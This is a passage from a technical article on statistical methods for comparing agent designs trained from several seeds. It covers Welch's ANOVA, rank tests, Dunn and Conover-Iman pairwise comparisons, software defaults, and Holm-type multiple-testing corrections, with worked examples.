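The same thing happens with Kruskal-Wallis. In *An Empirical Comparison of the ANOVA F-Test, Normal Scores Test and Kruskal-Wallis*, Feir-Walsh and Toothaker (1974) simulated four exponential groups with equal means but variances of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. With 200 scores in total and the largest variances in the smallest groups, Kruskal-Wallis rejected 38.1% of the time and the F test 9.2%. When they shifted the groups to make the medians equal instead of the means, the Kruskal-Wallis rate fell to 9.5%. They recommended the F test for hypotheses about means and Kruskal-Wallis for hypotheses about medians.

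The second half of that advice is only roughly right. For the groups with the smallest and largest variances, making the medians equal lowers the narrower group's win rate from 60% to 53%, and with enough data, a test of win rates will detect the remaining 3 points above 50%. The Brunner-Munzel test, a modified two-group rank test, allows for unequal spread. In simulations with unequal spread and unequal sample sizes, *Analyzing lognormal data* found that it had more power than Mann-Whitney, though slightly less than a Welch t-test on the logarithms of the scores.

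### Welch's ANOVA

B. L. Welch published a version of ANOVA in 1951 that drops the assumption of equal variances. It gives each group a weight $w_j = n_j/s_j^2$, where $s_j^2$ is the group's own variance, so that erratic groups count for less. With $W$ for the sum of the weights and $\tilde{x}$ for the weighted average of the group means, the statistic is

$$F_W = \frac{\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_j w_j(\bar{x}_j - \tilde{x})^2}{1 + \frac{2(k-2)}{k^2-1}\,Q}, \qquad Q = \sum_j \frac{(1 - w_j/W)^2}{n_j - 1}$$

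The researcher compares it with an F distribution that has $k-1$ and $(k^2-1)/(3Q)$ degrees of freedom.

The weights are 0.220 for A, 0.012 for B and 0.200 for C. B gets less than 3% of the total weight, so the test mostly compares A with C. $F_W$ is 16.3 with 2 and 7.2 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of about 0.002, compared with 0.067 from ordinary ANOVA on the same scores. If B's collapsed run had scored 1 instead of 31, Welch's p-value would still be about 0.002. On these data, then, Welch's test provides most of the benefit of ranking while still comparing means.

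Simulations support Welch's ANOVA when unequal variances are the main problem. Minitab, which sells statistical software, reports in *Did Welch's ANOVA Make Fisher's Classic One-Way ANOVA Obsolete?* that the false-positive rate at the 0.05 level ranged from 0.02 to 0.22 for ordinary ANOVA and from 0.046 to 0.054 for Welch's.

Welch's ANOVA doesn't correct for strong skew. Cribbie, Fiksenbaum and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of Nonnormality on Test Statistics for One-Way Independent Groups Designs*, describe it as robust only when departures from normality are mild to moderate. Its error rate can still be much lower than a rank test's when the hypothesis is that the means are equal. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect* cites a comparison on lognormal scores with unequal variances, where the two-group Welch test had an error rate of 0.083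 and the Wilcoxon test 0.491.

Welch's method has trouble with rare collapses because its weights depend on variances estimated from the scores. If a design collapses in one run out of ten, five seeds will include no collapse 59% of the time. The design then appears both better and steadier than it is, and the test gives its inflated mean a large weight. No other formula could correct this from the same five scores, because they contain no trace of the collapse.

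Cribbie and colleagues recommend combining Welch's method with trimmed means, which drop a fixed share of the scores from each end. In their simulations, with an average of about 30 scores per group, this gave the best combination of false-positive control and power for skewed data with unequal variances. With five runs, the usual 20% trim removes the best and the worst run, so B loses its collapsed run and its average rises from 67.0 to 74.0. Trimming may be acceptable when an extreme value is a measurement error, but a collapsed run is a real outcome of training.

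### Mean scores or wins

ANOVA and Welch's ANOVA compare mean scores, while rank tests compare how often one design outscores another. When the distributions differ only by a shift, both approaches favour the same design, and efficiency is a fair way to choose between them. Otherwise they can favour different designs, and running more seeds will not resolve the difference.

Suppose design D scores around 70, while design E scores around 75 in four runs out of five but collapses to around 10 in the fifth, with a standard deviation of 2 around each level. E beats D in about 77% of pairings, but its mean is only 62. By the usual power formulas, a rank test needs about 18 runs of each design for an 80% chance of detecting that E usually beats D. A test of means needs about 84 of each to detect that D has the higher average, because the collapses that lower E's mean also make it hard to estimate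 precisely. A researcher with 30 runs of each will therefore often find a significant advantage for E using ranks, even though D has the higher mean and a test of means would be inconclusive.

Researchers who care about expected return, the average reward that a newly trained agent will earn, should compare means, which here favour D.

The case for ranks is stronger when the scoring scale is arbitrary. Suppose one design scores 10 and 1,000 points in two runs of a video game, and another scores 100 and 200. The first design has the higher mean in points (505 against 150), but the second has the higher mean on a base-10 logarithmic scale (2.15 against 2.00). The ranks are the same on both scales, and each design scores higher in half of the pairings between their runs. If there is no reason to prefer points to their logarithms, a conclusion about means depends partly on an arbitrary choice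 of scale.

### Testing for normality first

A common recommendation is to choose the test after checking the data. For example, *A Step-by-step Statistical Decision Framework for a Gender-inclusive Approach*, written for sport and exercise science, recommends ANOVA if the scores pass checks for normality and equal variances, Welch's ANOVA if only the variances fail, and Kruskal-Wallis whenever normality fails, even if the variances are also unequal. Zimmerman's results count against that last recommendation if the researcher wants to compare means, because rank tests reject equal means most often when scores are both skewed and unequally spread.

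The first step is also unreliable with five seeds. Cribbie and colleagues point out that the performance of normality tests depends heavily on sample size. In the running example, the Shapiro-Wilk test, a standard check for normality, gives B's scores a borderline p-value of about 0.05, even though one run is 36 points below the group's mean. A design that collapses one time in ten has a 59% chance of showing no collapse in five runs, and the sample then contains no collapse for a normality test to detect. With hundreds of runs, the test will detect departures from normality too small to affect ANOVA.

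Checking the variances first has similar problems. Kim and Cribbie (2017) report that simulation studies found unacceptable false-positive rates when researchers used a variance test to choose between ordinary ANOVA and a robust alternative. As with switching to ranks after seeing an ANOVA result, the researcher uses the same scores to choose the test and then to compute its p-value.

For trained agents, the rule also makes the researcher's question depend on chance. Two laboratories could train the same designs from five seeds each, and only one might see a collapse. That laboratory would compare ranks while the other compared means, and with designs like D and E they could publish opposite conclusions even if neither made an arithmetic mistake.

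## 1964 to 1979: finding which groups differ

Two methods from this period use the joint ranks behind H to find which pairs of designs differ. Both start from the difference between two designs' mean ranks, which in the running example is 8.2 for A and C, 5.6 for B and C, and 2.6 for A and B. They differ in how they estimate how large a difference chance alone could produce.

### Dunn's test

In 1964 Dunn divided the difference by the standard error it would have if all the distributions were identical:

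$$z = \frac{\bar{R}_i - \bar{R}_j}{\sqrt{\dfrac{N(N+1)}{12}\left(\dfrac{1}{n_i} + \dfrac{1}{n_j}\right)}}$$

The term $N(N+1)/12$ is the variance of all the ranks, calculated with $N-1$ in the denominator. For fifteen runs it is 20, which gives every pair a standard error of $\sqrt{20 \times 2/5}$, or 2.83 ranks. The researcher then compares $z$ with a normal distribution.

Dunn's procedure had no preliminary omnibus test. It guarded against false positives by dividing the significance level by the number of comparisons. For three pairs at the 0.05 level, this raises the threshold for $z$ from 1.96 to 2.39. The difference between A and C ($z = 2.90$) exceeds this threshold, but the difference between B and C ($z = 1.98$) does not.

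Dunn thought 0.05 was often too strict for a whole set of comparisons and used 0.20 in the paper's example of 383 patients at a Los Angeles hospital. Patients who had someone able to care for them at home came from more prestigious occupations than those whose relative or friend could not. The $z$ for that comparison was 2.02, above the threshold of 1.83 for three comparisons at the 0.20 level but below the 2.39 needed at 0.05. At 0.20, B and C would also count as different.

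Conover and Iman credit the method to a 1963 thesis by Nemenyi, although most people attribute it to Dunn. Nemenyi used the square root of the critical value for H as the threshold, which limits false positives across all possible contrasts, including comparisons between combinations of groups. Nemenyi's threshold is close to Dunn's for three designs (2.45 and 2.39), but well above it for the 45 pairs among ten designs (4.11 and 3.26).

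### Joint or separate ranking

The alternative is to rank each pair of designs separately and run a Mann-Whitney test on each pair. Steel published a procedure of this kind in 1960, with tables for samples of up to six. Ranking A and B separately leaves out C, whereas the joint ranks also reflect how A and B each did against C.

If every design has $n$ runs, and $p_{ij}$ is the share of pairings in which a run of design $i$ beats a run of design $j$, then

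$$\bar{R}_i - \bar{R}_j = n\left[(p_{ij} - p_{ji}) + \sum_{l \neq i,j}(p_{il} - p_{jl})\right]$$

The first term compares the two designs directly, and the sum compares their results against the other designs. B beats A in 72% of pairings and loses 28%, which contributes 2.2 ranks to the difference between them. B also wins 8% of its pairings with C, while A wins none, which adds 0.4. For C and B, the direct comparison contributes 4.2 of the 5.6 ranks, and their results against A contribute 1.4.

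Dunn compared joint and separate ranking for groups that do not overlap. Joint ranking was better at separating groups with many others between them, and separate ranking was better at separating neighbours. Suppose three designs have five runs each, every run of the second beats every run of the first, and every run of the third beats every run of the second. The mean ranks of neighbouring designs then differ by 5, which gives a Dunn's $z$ of 1.77 and a p-value of 0.077 before correction. The exact Mann-Whitney p-value for the same pair is 0.008. For the first and third designs, Dunn's p-value is 0.0004, while the Mann-Whitney value is still 0.008.

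The conclusion of Dunn's paper states the opposite, that joint ranking may be better for groups that are close together. It also says joint ranking gives the larger $z$ in the hospital example, but the paper's table has 2.02 for joint ranking and 2.06 for separate ranking. Both statements would be right if the names of the two procedures were swapped, so this is probably a slip.

In 1964 the main advantage of joint ranking was that someone working by hand had to sort the data only once. Dunn suggested separate ranking for small samples, because the joint method had no tables yet and its normal approximation needs larger samples. Five seeds per design is a small sample in this sense.

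### Conover and Iman's version

Dunn's standard error is correct if no designs differ. If some do, the variance of all the ranks includes the differences between designs as well as the scatter within them, so the standard error overstates how much a mean rank varies by chance, and the test loses power. *Exact p-values for pairwise comparison of Friedman rank sums* describes the same loss of power in tests that follow the Friedman test, a relative of Kruskal-Wallis that ranks scores within blocks, such as separate tasks.

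In 1979 Conover and Iman replaced the total variance with the variance inside the groups. Their method is Fisher's least significant difference applied to ranks. Fisher's method runs a t-test on each pair but estimates the scatter from all the groups, using the within-group mean square from ANOVA. In its protected form, the researcher makes these comparisons only after a significant F test. Conover and Iman used the joint ranks as the data and the Kruskal-Wallis test as the first stage. The statistic for each pair is

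$$t = \frac{\bar{R}_i - \bar{R}_j}{\sqrt{S^2 \cdot \dfrac{N-1-H}{N-k}\left(\dfrac{1}{n_i} + \dfrac{1}{n_j}\right)}}$$

and the researcher compares it with a t distribution that has $N-k$ degrees of freedom. Here $S^2$ is the variance of all the ranks. Without ties it equals Dunn's $N(N+1)/12$. With ties, the researcher calculates it from the averaged ranks and uses the tie-corrected H:

$$S^2 = \frac{1}{N-1}\left(\sum R^2 - \frac{N(N+1)^2}{4}\right)$$

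where the sum covers the squared ranks of all the runs.

The factor $(N-1-H)/(N-k)$ is the only difference between this standard error and Dunn's. It is also the denominator of the F ratio on ranks, and multiplying $S^2$ by it gives the within-group mean square of the ranks.

If H equals $k-1$, its average under the null hypothesis, the factor is 1 and the two standard errors are equal. A larger H makes the factor smaller, so the same difference in mean ranks gives a larger $t$. In the running example the factor is (14 − 8.78)/12, or 0.435, which reduces the standard error from 2.83 to 1.87 ranks. With fifteen runs and three designs, any H above the usual chi-square threshold of 5.99 makes the standard error at least 18% smaller than Dunn's.

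In the example of three designs that do not overlap, H is 12.5 and the factor falls to 0.125. The standard error is then exactly 1 rank, so neighbouring designs have a $t$ of 5.0 and a p-value of 0.0003, where Dunn's test gives 0.077.

### Comparing the three agents

For the running example, Conover and Iman's formula gives $t$ = 8.2/1.87 = 4.40 for A and C, 3.00 for B and C, and 1.39 for A and B, each with 12 degrees of freedom. The table compares the p-values with those from the other two tests. None of these p-values is corrected for the number of comparisons.

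| Pair | Difference in mean ranks | Conover-Iman | Dunn | Mann-Whitney (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 8.2 | 0.0009 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| B and C | 5.6 | 0.011 | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| A and B | 2.6 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

At an uncorrected 0.05 threshold, all three tests find that C differs significantly from both A and B, and none finds a significant difference between A and B. The strength of the evidence varies most for B and C. Even a slight correction would make Dunn's p-value of 0.048 non-significant, while the Conover-Iman p-value is less than a quarter as large.

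Part of that advantage comes from assuming that ranks are equally scattered in every group, which B's collapsed run makes doubtful. The Conover-Iman formula uses one estimate of scatter for every pair, but B's ranks run from 1 to 11 and account for 63% of the within-group sum of squares. The estimate is therefore too large for comparing A with C and too small for any comparison that involves B. If we estimate the scatter from the ranks of B and C alone, the standard error for that pair rises from 1.87 to 2.09 and the p-value from 0.011 to about 0.028, close to the Mann-Whitney result. The conclusion that C differs from A still holds, but the evidence that C differs from B is weaker than we would infer from the original p-value of 0.011.

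### The 1979 simulation

Conover and Iman compared their method with Fisher's protected method on the original scores, using the same simulations in which they compared H with F. They tested pairs of groups only when the omnibus test was significant at the 0.05 level. In the conditions with differences, only one of the six pairs was identical. The table gives the share of pairs that differed significantly under each method at a second-stage threshold of 0.05, and omits the doubtful lognormal results.

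| Scores | Method | All groups identical | Identical pair, other groups differ | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Fisher | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.379 |
| | Conover-Iman | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.380 |
| Exponential | Fisher | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.131 |
| | Conover-Iman | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.139 |
| Cauchy | Fisher | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.019 |
| | Conover-Iman | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.087 |

With normal scores, ranking did not reduce the power to detect pairs that differed, even though slightly fewer experiments passed the Kruskal-Wallis test and reached the second stage. With Cauchy scores, the rank method detected more than four times as many of the real differences. It also produced more false positives for the identical pair in all three cases, though the rate never exceeded 5%.

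Unequal spread probably explains much of the gap in false positives. The two groups that scored higher were also more variable, so Fisher's pooled estimate of spread was too large for the identical pair. This made the test's false positives unusually rare, at only 0.3% in the exponential case. Ranking reduces the influence of the widely spread scores, which weakens this effect.

Relaxing the second-stage threshold to 0.10 raised the rank method's detection rate for normal scores from 38.0% to 43.4%, but it also raised the false positive rate for the identical pair from 3.3% to 6.3%.

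Conover and Iman wrote that their study was "not extensive" and gave "some support" to their method. They did not simulate Dunn's test or the Mann-Whitney comparisons, so the results do not show that their method is better than either. Their case against Dunn's test relied on earlier simulations by Lin and Haseman, who found that the test gave up too much power to avoid false positives, and that Mann-Whitney tests after a significant H balanced the two better. Conover and Iman preferred their own method to those Mann-Whitney tests because it needs no re-ranking, and they left a comparison of power to future work.

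The smallest simulated group had seven scores, more than many studies of agents have. Each condition where groups differed contained only one identical pair, so the simulation could not measure how often false positives occur when several designs are identical and another differs. In that case, tests on mean ranks can fail to control the family-wise error rate, according to *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015).

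### A yardstick without a correction

Conover and Iman proposed the pairwise comparisons without any correction for their number. They wanted a compromise between methods that avoid false positives but lose power and repeated two-group tests, which produce too many false positives. As a safeguard, the researcher runs the Kruskal-Wallis test first and stops if H is not significant. If all the designs are identical, this limits the share of experiments with any false claim to about 5%.

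The second-stage p-values do not have their usual meaning, because the researcher calculates them only when H is large. Conover and Iman called the second stage "merely a convenient yardstick for separating some treatments from others". In their simulation of four identical normal groups, the method declared only 1.6% of pairs different, but that average includes the 96% of experiments that stopped at the first stage. In the 3.9% that continued, it declared about 2.5 of the six pairs different. A pairwise p-value of 0.01 is therefore much less surprising after a false alarm from H than it would normally be.

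Later users added corrections. For example, *DBBRBF* (2018), a study of methods for predicting software defects, compared five methods with a Kruskal-Wallis test (p = 0.039), then ran the Conover-Iman and Dunn comparisons with Holm's correction. It notes that the Conover-Iman method tends to find most or all pairs different, and that Dunn's test is more conservative. We would expect this difference because the Conover-Iman method has a smaller standard error, but the difference doesn't show which method is right about the extra pairs.

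### Software

Researchers now usually run these comparisons with a Python or R package. The packages use the same $t$ formula but differ in default corrections and the p-values they print. The table draws on four manuals: scikit-posthocs' *scikit_posthocs.posthoc_conover*, PMCMRplus' *Conover's All-Pairs Rank Comparison Test*, DescTools' *Conover's Test of Multiple Comparisons*, and Dinno's manual for conover.test, *Conover-Iman Test of Multiple Comparisons Using Rank Sums*.

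| Package | Language | Default correction | Compare the printed p-value with |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-posthocs | Python | None | 0.05 |
| PMCMRplus | R | Tukey's | 0.05 |
| conover.test | R | None | 0.025 |
| DescTools | R | Holm's | 0.05 |

By default, the scikit-posthocs function returns uncorrected p-values, as Conover and Iman intended. But Terpilowski (2026) recommends controlling the family-wise error rate in *scikit-posthocs Documentation*. The tutorial runs the Kruskal-Wallis test in SciPy, a separate package, and then calls the Conover-Iman function with `p_adjust='holm'`.

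By default, PMCMRplus computes p-values from the studentized range distribution, which describes the gap between the largest and smallest of several means. This is Tukey's method, and it already accounts for the number of designs. For three designs and 12 degrees of freedom, it raises the threshold for $t$ from 2.18 to 2.67, and B and C still differ in the running example. If the user chooses Holm's correction instead, the package uses the ordinary $t$ distribution.

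The most likely mistake is to read the p-values from conover.test as two-sided. The package prints one-sided p-values unless the user sets `altp=TRUE`, so for B and C it would print about 0.0055 instead of 0.011. It would print a two-sided p-value of 0.08 as 0.04, and a reader who compared that with 0.05 would wrongly call the pair significant. When the user asks for Holm's correction, the package marks the significant pairs with stars, and Dinno warns that the adjusted p-values alone are not enough to decide which pairs are significant. These are the defaults in version 1.1.7, from May 2026. Dinno (2026), in *conover.test*, lists version 1.2.1, released in October, so users should check the manual for the version they have installed.

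Dinno describes the comparisons as valid only if the Kruskal-Wallis test has rejected its null hypothesis, but neither PMCMRplus nor conover.test enforces this. Pohlert's PMCMRplus code (*Conover's All-Pairs Rank Comparison Test*) calculates H for the standard error, then returns the pairwise p-values whether or not H is significant. Dinno's conover.test code (*R/conover.test.R*, 2024) prints the Kruskal-Wallis result by default, but it also goes on to the comparisons whatever the result. The researcher therefore has to check H first and stop if it is not significant.

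## 1979: Holm's correction for several tests

Conover and Iman left their pairwise p-values uncorrected and relied on the Kruskal-Wallis test to limit false positives. In the same year, *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) introduced a correction that works on p-values from any set of tests.

### Weak and strong control

The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false positive in a set of tests, called the family. A procedure has weak control if it keeps this rate at or below 0.05 when every null hypothesis in the family is true, and strong control if it does so for any combination of true and false null hypotheses.

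Weak control is of little use when some designs really do differ. In a partial null, some groups are identical and others differ. For example, three of four designs might be identical and the fourth far better. The Kruskal-Wallis test will then almost always be significant because of the fourth design, so it no longer limits false positives in comparisons among the other three. With normal scores and many runs, uncorrected tests on those three pairs give at least one false positive about 12% of the time. In *Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, Shaffer (1995) lists Fisher's protected method, which Conover and Iman adapted to ranks, among the procedures with only weak control. Shaffer considers weak control unsatisfactory without other safeguards.

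Strong control at the 5% level limits the probability that an experiment produces any false rejections to at most 5%. It doesn't mean that 95% of significant results are correct. As Hemerik (2026) points out in *Multiple Testing*, if every null hypothesis is true, every rejection is a mistake.

### The Bonferroni rule

The Bonferroni rule divides the significance level $\alpha$, usually 0.05, by the number of tests $m$, and rejects each null whose p-value is at most $\alpha/m$. It rests on Boole's inequality, which says that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. If $m_0$ of the nulls are true, then

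$$P(\text{at least one false positive}) \le m_0 \cdot \frac{\alpha}{m} \le \alpha$$

The inequality holds however the tests depend on one another, so it applies even though the A–B and A–C comparisons share A's runs. But the Bonferroni rule is stricter than necessary when some nulls are false. If A and B are identical and C differs from both, only the A–B null is true, and the rule limits the error rate to 0.0167, a third of what the researcher was willing to accept.

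### Holm's procedure

Holm's procedure starts with the Bonferroni threshold and relaxes it after each rejection:

1. Put the p-values in order, from the smallest, $p_{(1)}$, to the largest, $p_{(m)}$.
2. Compare $p_{(1)}$ with $\alpha/m$. If it is larger, stop and reject nothing.
3. Otherwise reject that null and compare $p_{(2)}$ with $\alpha/(m-1)$, then $p_{(3)}$ with $\alpha/(m-2)$, and so on.
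4. Stop at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Do not reject that null or any after it.

With three comparisons, the thresholds are 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. Holm's procedure rejects everything that the Bonferroni rule rejects and sometimes more.

Most software reports adjusted p-values, which the researcher can compare directly with 0.05:

$$p^{\text{adj}}_{(i)} = \min\left(1,\ \max_{j \le i}\,(m-j+1)\,p_{(j)}\right)$$

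The maximum over $j \le i$ enforces the stopping rule. For example, multiplying p-values of 0.020, 0.022 and 0.040 by 3, 2 and 1 gives 0.060, 0.044 and 0.040. At the 0.05 level, the two larger p-values would then appear significant even though the procedure had stopped at the smallest. The running maximum raises their adjusted values to 0.060, so all three are tied. Such ties also occurred in *evalci* (2026), a comparison of nine language models on a multiple-choice benchmark, where three pairs of models had the same adjusted p-value of 0.065.

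Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, suggested that researchers may have neglected Holm's method because it was usually described as a sequence of rejections. They promoted the adjusted p-values as a remedy.

### Why it works

Holm's proof starts with the first true null that the procedure rejects, if there is one. All nulls rejected earlier were false, and there are only $m - m_0$ false nulls, so at least $m_0$ nulls remained at that step. The threshold was therefore at most $\alpha/m_0$, and so was this true null's p-value. By Boole's inequality, the chance that any of the $m_0$ true nulls has such a small p-value is at most $m_0 \times \alpha/m_0 = \alpha$.

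The proof requires only that each p-value be valid when its own null is true. A valid p-value then falls at or below 0.01 no more than 1% of the time, at or below 0.05 no more than 5% of the time, and so on. Holm's correction can't fix p-values that are too small to begin with, for example because someone counted test episodes as runs. Later critics examined whether Conover-Iman p-values meet this requirement when a third design differs.

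Holm illustrated the gain in power with ten hypothetical independent tests of whether a normally distributed measurement with a standard deviation of 1 has a mean above zero. Four of the true means were 0, two were 3 and four were 6. The probability of rejecting both null hypotheses for the means of 3 was 0.439 with the Bonferroni rule and 0.565 with Holm's procedure. Holm's procedure almost always rejects the four null hypotheses for the means of 6, so it usually compares the p-values for the means of 3 with thresholds of 0.05/6 and 0.05/5 instead of 0.05/10.

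The gain is smaller when few null hypotheses are clearly false. Hemerik tested 279 possible predictors of house prices, and the Bonferroni rule rejected 36 null hypotheses. After those rejections, Holm's threshold rose only from 0.00018 to 0.00021, and his method rejected no others.

Holm also noted that the method does not produce narrower confidence intervals. A researcher who wants 95% confidence that the intervals for all three pairs are correct still needs the Bonferroni width, a 98.3% interval for each pair. A pair with a raw p-value of 0.02 could therefore have a Holm-adjusted p-value of 0.04 and an interval that includes zero.

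### The three agents after correction

The table applies Holm's correction to the three sets of pairwise p-values from the running example, using the values before rounding.

| Pair | Conover-Iman | Dunn | Mann-Whitney (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.003 | 0.011 | 0.024 |
| B and C | 0.022 | 0.095 | 0.063 |
| A and B | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

After Holm's correction, the difference between A and C is still significant at the 0.05 level in all three tests. The difference between B and C was significant in all three before correction, but remains so only in the Conover-Iman comparison. The Bonferroni rule leads to the same conclusions here, although its p-values for B and C are higher, at 0.033, 0.143 and 0.095.

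The choice of pairwise test therefore determines whether the researcher can report that C beats B. The researcher has to make this choice before seeing the scores, just like the choice between ANOVA and ranks. Hemerik likewise warns that choosing the significance level $\alpha$ after looking at the adjusted p-values can invalidate the procedure.

### Closed testing and Shaffer's refinement

Holm's procedure is a special case of closed testing, which Marcus, Peritz and Gabriel described in 1976. In closed testing, the researcher tests each null and every combination of nulls, such as "A equals B and C equals D", and rejects a null only if its own test and the test of every combination that includes it are significant at 0.05. A false positive can occur only if the test of the combination of all the true nulls is significant, which happens at most 5% of the time. Hommel (1988), in *A Stagewise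 Rejective Multiple Test Procedure Based on a Modified Bonferroni Test*, notes that testing every combination with the Bonferroni rule gives Holm's procedure.

Closed testing is simple with exactly three designs. If A equals B and B equals C, all three are equal, and the same is true of any other two pairs. The only combination to test is therefore that all three designs are equal, and the Kruskal-Wallis test does that. If H is significant at 0.05, a researcher who planned this sequence can test each pair at 0.05 without Holm's correction, provided that the pairwise test is valid when the third design differs. Mann-Whitney tests meet this condition because they leave out the third design's scores. In the running example, H is significant and the uncorrected Mann-Whitney p-value for B and C is 0.032, so C differs from both other agents.

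A fourth design changes this, because before rejecting "A equals B", the researcher must also reject that all four are equal, that A, B and C are equal, that A, B and D are equal, and that A equals B while C equals D. The Kruskal-Wallis test on all four designs tests only the first of these hypotheses.

In 1986 Shaffer used the same logic to improve Holm's thresholds. Holm divides $\alpha$ by the number of nulls not yet rejected, but sometimes those nulls cannot all be true. If A and C differ, B cannot equal both, so at most one of the two remaining nulls is true. For three designs, the divisors are therefore 3, 1 and 1 instead of 3, 2 and 1. For four designs, they are 6, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1 instead of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1.

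With Shaffer's refinement, the adjusted p-value for B and C falls to 0.032 with Mann-Whitney and 0.048 with Dunn's test, so all three pairwise tests now separate C from B, though Dunn's only barely. A stronger version of the refinement also accounts for which pairs the researcher has already rejected. This version is laborious when there are many groups, so Donoghue developed an algorithm for it in *Implementing Shaffer's multiple comparison procedure for a large number of groups*.

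The refinement is valid when each null hypothesis is that two designs have identical score distributions, but it fails if the null is only that each design wins half the time. Suppose one design always scores 4, another always scores 6, and a third scores 0 or 10 with equal probability. The third wins half of its pairings against each of the others, but the second always beats the first. Exactly one of the three nulls is then false, and Shaffer's divisors are correct only if that is impossible.

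### Hochberg, Hommel and the false discovery rate

Other corrections can reject more nulls than Holm's, but they assume more about how the tests depend on one another or guarantee less. *A Sharper Bonferroni Procedure for Multiple Tests of Significance* (Hochberg, 1988) keeps Holm's thresholds but starts from the largest p-value. The researcher works down until a p-value is at or below its threshold, then rejects that null and every null with a smaller p-value. For p-values of 0.030, 0.040 and 0.045, Hochberg's procedure rejects all three nulls because 0.045 is below 0.05, while Holm's rejects none because 0.030 is above 0.0167.

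Hommel's method is closed testing that uses Simes's test instead of the Bonferroni rule. Simes's test rejects a combination of $n$ nulls if, for at least one $j$, the $j$-th smallest p-value is at most $j\alpha/n$. It therefore takes account of several moderately small p-values, whereas the Bonferroni rule uses only the smallest.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among all rejections, counting the share as zero when nothing is rejected. It finds the largest $j$ for which the $j$-th smallest p-value is at most $j\alpha/m$, and rejects the null hypotheses with the $j$ smallest p-values.

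Hommel illustrated the differences between the methods with ten p-values: 0.0021, 0.0074, 0.0093, 0.0106, 0.0121, 0.0218, 0.0238, 0.0352, 0.0466 and 0.0605. Comparing five designs in pairs also gives ten p-values. The table shows each method's results for Hommel's values.

| Method | Nulls rejected | What it limits | Assumption about dependence between tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 1 | Family-wise error rate | None |
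| Holm | 1 | Family-wise error rate | None |
| Holm with Shaffer's divisors | 2 | Family-wise error rate | None |
| Hochberg | 1 | Family-wise error rate | Independence or certain positive dependence |
| Hommel | 3 | Family-wise error rate | Independence or certain positive dependence |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 8 | False discovery rate | Independence or certain positive dependence |

If the ten tests are known to be pairwise comparisons of five designs, Hommel's method can use the same logic as Shaffer's, and it then rejects five of the ten hypotheses.

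Pairwise comparisons of agents are not independent, and Donoghue knew of no proof that the methods based on Simes's test control the family-wise error rate for all pairs. Simulations are reassuring, though. When Hommel simulated all pairwise comparisons of five identical groups with normally distributed statistics, Simes's test rejected 4.4% of the time and the Bonferroni rule 4.0%. Shaffer says the differences in power between Holm, Hochberg and Hommel are usually small. Holm is therefore the safer choice for comparing a few agents.

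Holm's procedure loses some power because it makes no assumptions about how the tests depend on each other. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) lists overly conservative family-wise corrections among the mistakes that well-meaning researchers make in small AI evaluations, and Hemerik warns that Holm's method has low power for pairwise comparisons. The loss is small at the first step. For three designs with five runs each, Holm's first threshold for $t$ is 2.78, compared with 2.67 for Tukey's method, which is designed for pairwise comparisons. At later steps, Shaffer's divisors recover part of the lost power.

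Limiting the false discovery rate makes sense when a researcher is screening hundreds of settings and will retest the promising ones. It suits a headline claim less well, because adding easy comparisons can make a doubtful one significant. Suppose a researcher makes five comparisons, and the smallest p-value is 0.04 while the others are large. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure rejects nothing, because 0.04 is above the threshold of 0.05/5, or 0.01. If the researcher adds 45 comparisons against agents that act at random, all with tiny p-values, the threshold for 0.04 rises to 46 × 0.05/50, or 0.046, and that comparison becomes significant. With Holm's procedure, the threshold for 0.04 after those 45 rejections is still 0.05/5, or 0.01.

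### What counts as a family

All these methods require the researcher to decide which tests belong together. Suppose a paper compares three designs pairwise in four environments on two metrics, making 24 comparisons. If they form one family, Holm's first threshold is 0.0021. A Mann-Whitney test can't reach it with five seeds per design, where the smallest possible p-value is 0.0079, or with six, where it is 0.0022. If each combination of environment and metric has its own family of three comparisons, the first threshold is 0.0167, which five seeds can reach. But with eight such families, the chance of at least one false positive in the paper could be as high as 34% if the families were independent.

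Different readers can reasonably group the same results into different families. Shaffer describes a report on American school achievement that compared 40 states and other jurisdictions. The report tested all 780 pairs, each at 0.05/780. An official in one state cares only about the 39 comparisons that involve that state, and could test each at 0.05/39.

Some critics would correct much less often. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that a correction is necessary only when a researcher will reject a joint null if at least one of its tests is significant. On this view, a separate claim about one environment keeps its own 5% error rate however many other environments the paper tests. This is correct for a claim the researcher would have made in any case, but not if the researcher tests many environments and then puts the one that worked in the abstract. *Emergent Misalignment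 Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models, covers this case by treating tests as one family if the researcher could have picked the best result from among them.

The rule includes comparisons that the paper leaves out. *evalci* highlighted only the eight pairs of models that were adjacent in its ranking, but corrected for all 36 possible pairs. Shaffer quotes the French mathematician Cournot, who described the problem of unreported comparisons in 1843. He observed that someone could divide births by the parents' age, profession, wealth or religion until the share of boys looked unusual. Readers who saw only that division could not tell whether chance explained the result.

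For agents, the wording of the claim often determines whether the tests form a family. If the researcher will claim success when design C beats A in at least one of four environments, the four tests form a family. *The Trace Is the State* (2026), which trained teams of language-model agents from five seeds, treated its four benchmarks as a family for this reason. If the claim is that C beats A in all four environments, each test can use 0.05. The researcher makes that claim only if all four tests reject, so making it falsely requires rejecting a true null, which has at most a 0.05 chance of happening.

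Researchers can also name the important comparisons in advance. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) designated ten comparisons between its model and outside competitors as the primary family, applied Holm's correction to those, and reported the remaining results as secondary. Holm's paper also includes a weighted version, which gives more important hypotheses a larger share of $\alpha$ without excluding the others.

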